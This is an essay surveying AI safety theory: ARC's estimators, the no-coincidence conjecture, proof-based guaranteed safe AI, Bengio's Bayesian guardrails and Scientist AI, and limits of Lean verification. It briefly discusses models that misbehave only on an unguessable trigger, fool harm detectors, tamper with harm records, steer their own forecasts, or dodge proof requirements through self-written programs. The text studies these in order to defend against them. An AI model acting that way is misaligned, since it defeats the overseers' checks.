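ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, and must never assume that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other outputs to be 1. Winer applies the same rule to parts of a network, so an estimator can't infer from 100 samples that two neurons are correlated.

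The rule is meant for a model that behaves well on every input anyone tries. The ordinary inference, which treats 100 out of 100 as strong evidence, fails for such a model, so the rule is less unreasonable than it looks.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts have no explanation. A circuit might depend on ten of its input bits, with no further pattern. The explanation can identify those bits, but the estimator must still compute the output for each of the 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure, but has not shown this.

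The explanation can be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, as long as the estimator can use it. Someone still has to find it, so a second version of the principle adds an algorithm that tracks training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the same time as training itself. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

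Neyman has also asked whether there is always a short summary of the training process that is quick to compute and as useful as the full record. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), suggests a possible counterexample from cryptography. Let N be the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. The training record is a very long number *x*, and the trained model is the remainder of *b*ˣ after division by N. Anyone with *x* can also find the remainder of *c*ˣ after division by N for other numbers *c*. The remainder of *x* after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is a short summary that would work just as well.

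With N = 15, (3 − 1)(5 − 1) is 8. If *x* is 1,003, the summary is 3, and both 7¹⁰⁰³ and 7³ leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 15. But finding the summary seems to require factoring N. This is easy for 15, but no published method makes it feasible on an ordinary computer when N has many hundreds of digits. Ordinary training may never produce anything like this, but the example suggests that an explanation can exist without being findable in a reasonable time.

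### An estimator for random networks

ARC's clearest success concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest deep networks. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to each resulting number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator for MLPs with random weights. It uses a given network's weights to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

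It does this by tracking the distribution of the numbers in each layer, which it describes with **cumulants**. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The estimator keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K and proceeds as follows.

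1. It starts with the inputs, each of which has variance 1. All other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix, it computes the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule for sums.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials and uses the leading terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, it returns the mean.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer adds three times one input to four times another. The result is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, and no sampling is needed to find it. In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, so the estimator needs the higher cumulants.

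The series in step 3 works well for two different neurons because their covariance is typically small in a wide network. A neuron's own variance is not small, so cutting the series short for a repeated neuron causes an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. With this and one other correction, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking.

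Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to achieve a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and ε² is at most about 1/*n*². The constants grow with depth. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd started a contest to find better methods for random networks.

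Wu and colleagues also tested the estimator on rare events. They changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, the estimator had a relative error below 30% even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around one in 50 million.

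So in this setting, the chance of a rare failure can be estimated without observing one. An extreme output from a wide random network usually results from many small contributions that happen to add up, and cumulants describe such sums well. But a trained model might fail because of one particular phrase, and there is no reason to expect the first few cumulants to reveal that.

### Trained language models

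ARC had tried trained models first. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models of one to four layers would produce a particular rare token. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for oversampling them. Another fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to the rare outcome. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes how ARC then moved to random MLPs and the matching sampling principle.

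Importance sampling has a serious weakness as a safety method, because it must find inputs that cause the failure or come close to causing it. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a password that nobody can guess, the search will find nothing.

### Why not ask for a proof?

A proof that a network is accurate would be better than an estimate. Also in 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible input. This is manageable for four numbers from 0 to 63, which give about 17 million inputs, but ten numbers give more than 10¹⁸.

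A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it must use facts about how the network works, such as that it attends more to larger numbers. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful understanding led to better bounds.

The main difficulty was small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern. Suppose 10,000 of these each change an output by 0.01 in one direction or the other. A proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total error of 100. If they are independent, the typical total is 1. A heuristic argument can start from the presumption that they are independent, so it can give a useful answer where a short proof gives none. However, that answer is not guaranteed, and a guarantee about a whole AI system would require much more than the accuracy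 of one network.

### From an estimate to a safer model

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use its estimators. During training, a monitor would detect structure as it forms in the network and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then adjust the model to lower that probability, even if no catastrophe had appeared in a sample.

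Wu and colleagues tried the last step on a very small scale, training a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using only the estimated error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. They suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, but have not worked out how.

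Most of the other steps don't exist yet. ARC's work on detecting structure during training has focused on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final weights are trained. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He says doing so for AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models, one of which has 432 parameters, would be "a huge milestone".

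Describing the inputs is also difficult. Random MLPs receive normally distributed numbers, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC would need a learned model of the inputs, and would have to trust it. Such a model could contain a hypothesis that predicts well until an important moment and then predicts wrongly, like the simulated civilisations in Solomonoff's prior.

The estimator also needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC starts with a detector built from other AI models, but admits that a smarter model might fool the detector. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should jump when a model begins trying to take over, even if nobody has noticed, unless the model could take over in a way that an investigation would miss.

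One commenter objects more broadly that the same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what people wanted and on the circumstances, and that these facts are not in the model's weights. That seems right, but ARC does not claim to find these facts in the weights. Winer lists "something to align to" as a separate requirement, which better estimation would not supply.

### A former researcher's doubts

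David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little more than a year and became sceptical of its plans. His three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, cover the difficulty of finding explanations, of using them to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, and of estimating low probabilities. ARC recommended the posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

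One difficulty is how to score an explanation. A language model learns many separate facts, such as who Barack Obama is, and general patterns, such as that unsupported things fall. A good explanation should include the facts without justifying them, give the reason for the patterns, and not grow too long. ARC would need a single score that balances these aims correctly, so that gradient descent could search for explanations as it searches for weights.

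In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of ARC points out that one could have raised the same objection to neural networks. They don't have room to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, and nobody specifies when they should replace such facts with a theory, yet they learn to do so in training. The analogy is encouraging, but training works because developers can measure how well a network predicts, and nobody has an equally good measure for explanations. Winer replies that ARC's work has changed a great deal since Matolcsi wrote, and that the posts leave out much of what ARC now considers central.

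Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training it. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within six to twelve months.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

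Christiano's first bet resembles the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

Take a reversible circuit C with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and for a random circuit each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, the probability that none of them does is about

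(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, the expected number of such inputs is about 1,000, and the probability of finding none is e⁻¹⁰²⁴. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation π, such that

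- if P(C) is true, V accepts some π of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

If the second condition required 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. With 99%, the checker may sometimes accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions.

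ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could verify those well enough by trying a few random inputs. In the present version, the inputs that violate P(C) can be too rare for sampling to find.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) extends the question to neural networks. Its proposed coincidence is that no input makes all of a random network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. In a random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with depth, so those for one input reveal a lot about the others. Using an approximation for very wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over a standard normal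 input. ReLU meets this condition after 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output.

If the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, networks may often behave in surprising ways for reasons that no short explanation can convey, and ARC says it might then change direction. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason will usually be inscrutable.

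The conjecture still appears to be open. ARC thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a checker that works on every circuit anyone tries, but trusting it for that reason would be the kind of inference ARC forbids its estimators to make.

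## Can a proof guarantee that an AI system is safe?

ARC settled for estimates because short proofs about trained networks are hard to find. Other researchers still want proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling very capable AI, because no machine, however intelligent, can prove something false. Proofs can be extremely hard to find, but they are easy to check. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language that covers mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept a program from an AI system they distrust if the program comes with a proof that it does what they asked. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called **proof-carrying code**, in a 1998 thesis.

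Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea from programs to their effects on the world. Their design has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a **specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which accepts an output or a program only with a proof that it meets the specification in the world model.

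The proof may show that a violation never happens, or only that its probability is below some limit.

### A heater with a proof

Suppose an AI system writes a program to control the heater on the engineer's gas tank. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 80°C.

The world model has three rules. In a minute with the heater on, the temperature rises by 1 to 3 degrees. In a minute with it off, the temperature falls by 0 to 2 degrees. The sensor is never wrong by more than 1 degree. Like a credal set, the model gives ranges without assigning probabilities within them, so the proof has to cover every case in those ranges.

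The program turns the heater on only when the sensor reads 76 or less. The proof is by induction. Suppose the temperature is at most 80 now. If the heater is off, the temperature doesn't rise. If the heater is on, the sensor read at most 76, so the true temperature was at most 77 and will be at most 80 a minute later. A tank that starts at or below 80 therefore never exceeds 80. If the program used 77 as its threshold, the verifier would reject it, because the tank could be at 78 when the sensor reads 77 and reach 81 a minute later.

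The proof doesn't depend on how the program was made. A large neural network could decide when to heat the gas, even if nobody understands how it works, as long as a small verified program overrides it whenever the sensor reads above 76.

Suppose the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, perhaps because a switch sticks and the heater stays on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof about *n* steps gives a guarantee of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per minute, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day and about 59% for a year, which has 525,600 minutes.

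They suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If the temperature rises while the heater is supposed to be off, the world model is wrong, and a backup system should cut the power. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

### What researchers have verified

Other researchers try to prove properties of neural networks directly, whereas the heater's verifier never had to analyse one. They often try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input, such as slightly altering the pixels of a photograph, changes the network's answer.

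A tiny network shows how such proofs work. Its output is

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5),

where *x* is between 0 and 1 and ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method bounds each part separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 1, which isn't good enough. This bound is loose because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*.

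A method called branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If *x* is below 0.5, the second term is zero and the output is *x*. If *x* is 0.5 or more, the output is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. So the output never exceeds 0.5. But a network with 100 neurons that might be either on or off could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of these cases in large groups.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made mathematical proof one of its funding areas, which includes a programme called Safeguarded AI. The founding document, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), reported that formal methods already applied to some AI systems with more than 100 million parameters, though fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. Dalrymple concedes that verifying fully general AI may be impossible, and proposes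 using such AI to write specifications for particular tasks and then solutions that a verifier can certify.

According to the Longterm Wiki, the larger verified networks are still several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and the proofs cover limited properties such as local robustness. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems will mostly not be neural networks. They propose using AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk, describes a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

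Finding proofs has become much easier since these proposals appeared. In 2022 the best automated prover that Tegmark and Omohundro cite could prove 82.6% of a set of MetaMath theorems. By 2026 AI agents could write most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues' work on cooperating programs. Writing accurate world models and good specifications has not obviously become easier to the same degree.

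### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a system of symbols that captures the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that the design of part of its landing system was free of certain errors. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

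Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would approve a DNA sequence for synthesis only if its risk of harmful use was below some limit. But predicting what an unknown virus would do to people might require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the most that anyone could do.

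Steve Omohundro replied that simulation is not the only way to prove something about a physical system. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. Its energy,

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

never changes, so its distance *x* from the centre can never exceed √(2E/*k*). This is true for all time, and the proof doesn't require tracking the weight's movement. A commenter doubted that there were any such neat simplifications for minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their detailed behaviour would be hard to predict, but thought that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

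He also gave bridges as an example. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and most bridges stand for a very long time. If someone wrote these rules in Lean, an AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows the rules.

This is a sensible use of proof, but relying on it means accepting much of Dickson's argument. Such a proof shows that a design follows the rules, while confidence that the bridge will stand comes from long experience with those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% of bridges now fail per decade. Nobody has comparable experience with rules for advanced AI, and a system that looks for flaws in the rules is harder to guard against than wind or traffic.

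Harm is also difficult to specify. Some useful specifications are exact, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues, recommend starting with such cases. But a synthesiser that meets this specification might still make a new pathogen. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a model of what every user might do with the advice.

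Omohundro's broader answer is to build the proof requirement into infrastructure. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would reject any request without a proof of compliance, so a malicious AI system would have no hardware to act through. This would be a strong defence if the hardware were in place everywhere. He thinks a change on this scale will probably come only after AI-powered attacks have done great damage, and he accepts that getting ready in time is "our biggest challenge".

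Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics of world models that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and outsiders can dispute an assumption more easily when they can read it, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but complains that many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

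### Undecidability

Some critics make the stronger claim that safety is impossible to verify even with a perfect specification. They rely on **Rice's theorem**, which Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can determine for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's code as input and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own code, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

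Now suppose a perfect safety checker could determine whether any program would ever open a certain valve. Given a program P that has no access to the valve, write a new program:

1. Run P.
2. When P stops, open the valve.

The new program opens the valve exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses an argument of this kind. They assume for the sake of argument that there is a set of control strategies that would perfectly prevent harm, but conclude that no general procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine.

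The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) acknowledges that an algorithm can still answer the halting question for some programs. A proof that the heater program is safe, for example, is easy to find.

A proof-carrying system needs only this weaker kind of checker. It runs a program if a valid proof comes with it and refuses otherwise, so it never has to determine whether a program without a proof is safe. It therefore rejects some safe programs, though the loss can be minor. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and open the valve if it finds one. If PA is consistent, this program is safe, but by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove that it is. A checker that accepts only PA proofs would reject the program.

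Another answer to undecidability is to make every program stop. If the computer shuts a program down after a billion steps, anyone can find out what it does on a given input by running it in isolation for that long. Real computers also have limited memory, so halting is decidable for them in principle. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Nobody could wait that long, so the difficulty for real machines is the amount of computation needed, not undecidability.

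A time limit doesn't guarantee that a program is safe, because a message the program sends in its first second may do harm years after it stops. The specification still has to cover those effects. If an AI system can write and run other programs, they need proofs too. Otherwise, the system could evade the proof requirement by putting the dangerous part in a program it writes.

### How much communication does agreement take?

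Undecidability concerns the verifier, but Aran Nayebi has studied a limit that affects the specification, which people must agree on with each other and with the AI system. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers N participants, human and artificial, who must exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective differ by at most ε. The participants update their beliefs by Bayes's rule but may start with different priors.

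Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement requires the participants to exchange at least

*c* × M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, where *c* is a constant. More computing power doesn't help, because the bound counts messages and not calculation.

A simpler case shows why the number of objectives matters. Suppose one person has M unrelated values, each a number between 0 and 1, and an AI system knows nothing about them. To learn one value to within 0.01, the system must distinguish about 50 possibilities, which takes at least 5.6 bits. Learning one value reveals nothing about the others, so learning all of them takes at least 5.6 × M bits.

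These amounts may be manageable. If *c* were 1, then 1,000 participants could need about 6.6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01. The bound becomes impractical when M is astronomically large, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. Just 100 yes-or-no facts that might matter give about 10³⁰ possible situations. Human values are probably not that disorganised, since people apply the same few principles to many situations. The result also concerns the worst case. It is a good reason not to write down every human value separately, but it doesn't show that people and AI systems can't agree on a short list of things to avoid.

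### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

When nobody can write an accurate world model, a system might learn one from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though it is not known which. Most of the theories could disagree with the correct one, but the true probability of harm cannot be higher than the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns.

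Letting every theory block an action would be wasteful, because some theories are very implausible. Bengio and colleagues therefore start with a prior over theories, update it with Bayes's rule, and drop theories whose probability becomes too low. They must then show that they are unlikely to drop the true one.

Let P(*t*) be the prior probability of the true theory *t*, and let P(*t* | *z*) be its probability after data *z*. By Bayes's rule,

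1 / P(*t* | *z*) = Σⱼ P(*j*) Pⱼ(*z*) / (P(*t*) Pₜ(*z*)),

where Pⱼ(*z*) is the probability that theory *j* gives to the data. To average this over data from the true source, multiply by Pₜ(*z*) and add up over all *z*. The factor Pₜ(*z*) cancels, and the total is at most 1/P(*t*). So 1/P(*t* | *z*) never rises on average as data arrive. It is like the value of a bet that is fair or worse, and a gambler with such a bet has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ × P(*t*).

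The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ × P(*t*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm given by any theory in the set.

This holds at every step and for every action, even if the data come from a changing environment. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

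| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.35%. With α = 0.01, the guardrail drops theory C and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.0005, it keeps C and the bound is 60%. For 95% confidence in the bound, the true theory's prior probability must have been above 20% if α = 0.01, but only above 1% if α = 0.0005.

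The proof therefore assumes realizability, and in practice the true theory's prior probability also can't be too low. If describing the truth took 100 bits and the prior were Solomonoff's, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³² for 95% confidence. Almost any action would then be dangerous under some theory in the set. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They also prove a result that uses a single cautious theory, for independent samples from a fixed source. It holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

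The experiment tested the guardrails on a game with ten slot machines, in which a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game. Each game had at most 25 turns, and each setting was tested over 10,000 games. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the average chance of harm. So in this experiment the theorem offered no clear practical advantage over averaging, even though the true theory was always on the list.

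The cautious guardrail can help if an agent might tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict harm, while another predicts only that somebody will record harm. Their predictions match until the recording first fails, so earlier data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

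### A predictor with no aims of its own

The guardrail needs a predictor, and a highly capable predictor might have aims of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to build a predictor without such aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI, and gives a partly formal argument that it would be safe.

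Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up the writers' aims. LawZero's predictor would learn from labelled statements such as "an operator wrote on Monday that the valve is safe". "The valve is safe" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability because the valve's condition helps to explain what the operator wrote and what the sensors recorded. Users would then ask whether the valve is safe rather than what an operator would say.

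Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian probabilities given a fixed set of data. It must not reward the predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. Developers also must not choose between saved versions by how their forecasts turned out after deployment, since this could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues express this condition as a symmetry. In their example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast influences which. A predictor with an aim could steer the number to 5 by forecasting "up" whenever it is below 5 and "down" whenever it is above. Swapping up and down at every future step leaves the past and the prior unchanged, so a predictor that satisfies the symmetry must favour "down" at −3 as strongly as it favours "up" at 3. The steering predictor favours "up" at both, so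 it violates the symmetry. But a predictor that steers towards 0 can satisfy it, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

The symmetry doesn't prevent a dangerous predictor from arising by accident, so the main theorem bounds the chance of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a guardrail that withholds answers it considers harmful, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Group all predictors into bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and suppose that training never multiplies the fraction in any band by more than C. Then at every stage of training,

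probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either. For R, they argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and the mistakes were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

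They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a trained network's mistakes are unlikely to be close to independent. A single flaw, such as wrongly treating a certain style of conversation as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. The chance of all of them occurring might then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

For C, they argue that training gives dangerous predictors no advantage if it never rewards consequences. Removing that reward does remove an important source of danger, but training can still favour an unwanted solution without rewarding what makes it unwanted. Nobody rewarded the agent in the coin game for missing coins, but training still selected a policy that misses them when they move.

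Bengio and colleagues propose testing the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities rather than by what is true. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor can match those probabilities perfectly and still approve something disastrous. Thousands of answers that each add very little risk might together add a lot, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that they don't. A predictor also cannot act by itself. Companies that want an agent would have to connect it to software that proposes and carries out plans, and the safety argument for that software is still to come.

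## Is alignment theory short of proofs or of definitions?

Bengio and colleagues' theorem about dangerous predictors has a one-sentence proof. The hard part is defining "dangerous" usefully and bounding the theorem's two numbers for a real network. AI systems have become extremely good at finding proofs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and wrote the proof in Lean.

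Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes this as a reason for hope, because a model that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network. A commenter replied that this depends on whether automated safety research has anything to find, and suspected that no alignment method would survive a superintelligence with a strong motive to defeat it.

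A more basic difference between the two problems is that nobody has stated "this AI system is aligned" precisely enough to prove it. Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly, so mathematicians agreed in advance on what would count as a proof.

### What a Lean check establishes

If Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the file adds no axioms and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. People don't need to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it, but they still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant.

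Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ". In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

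A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so Lean will accept proofs about *n* as if it existed.

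A similar convention could ruin a safety theorem. In Lean's library, the least upper bound of a set of real numbers is 0 if the set has no upper bound. Suppose a specification defines a system's worst-case harm as the least upper bound of the harm over all possible outcomes, and requires it to be at most 1. A system that could do unlimited harm would then have a worst-case harm of 0, and Lean would accept a proof that it is safe.

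An expert can usually spot such problems in a short statement, but some statements are very long. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports never having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

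According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof itself. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and so unprovable. This reasoning works because mathematicians already had good grounds to believe the classification. A proof is much less reassuring for a new definition of safety, where an easy proof may mean that the definition is too weak.

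The formal statement sometimes differs from the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

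Someone independent also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic to check that it compiled. Lean has also had a bug in the small core program that checks proofs.

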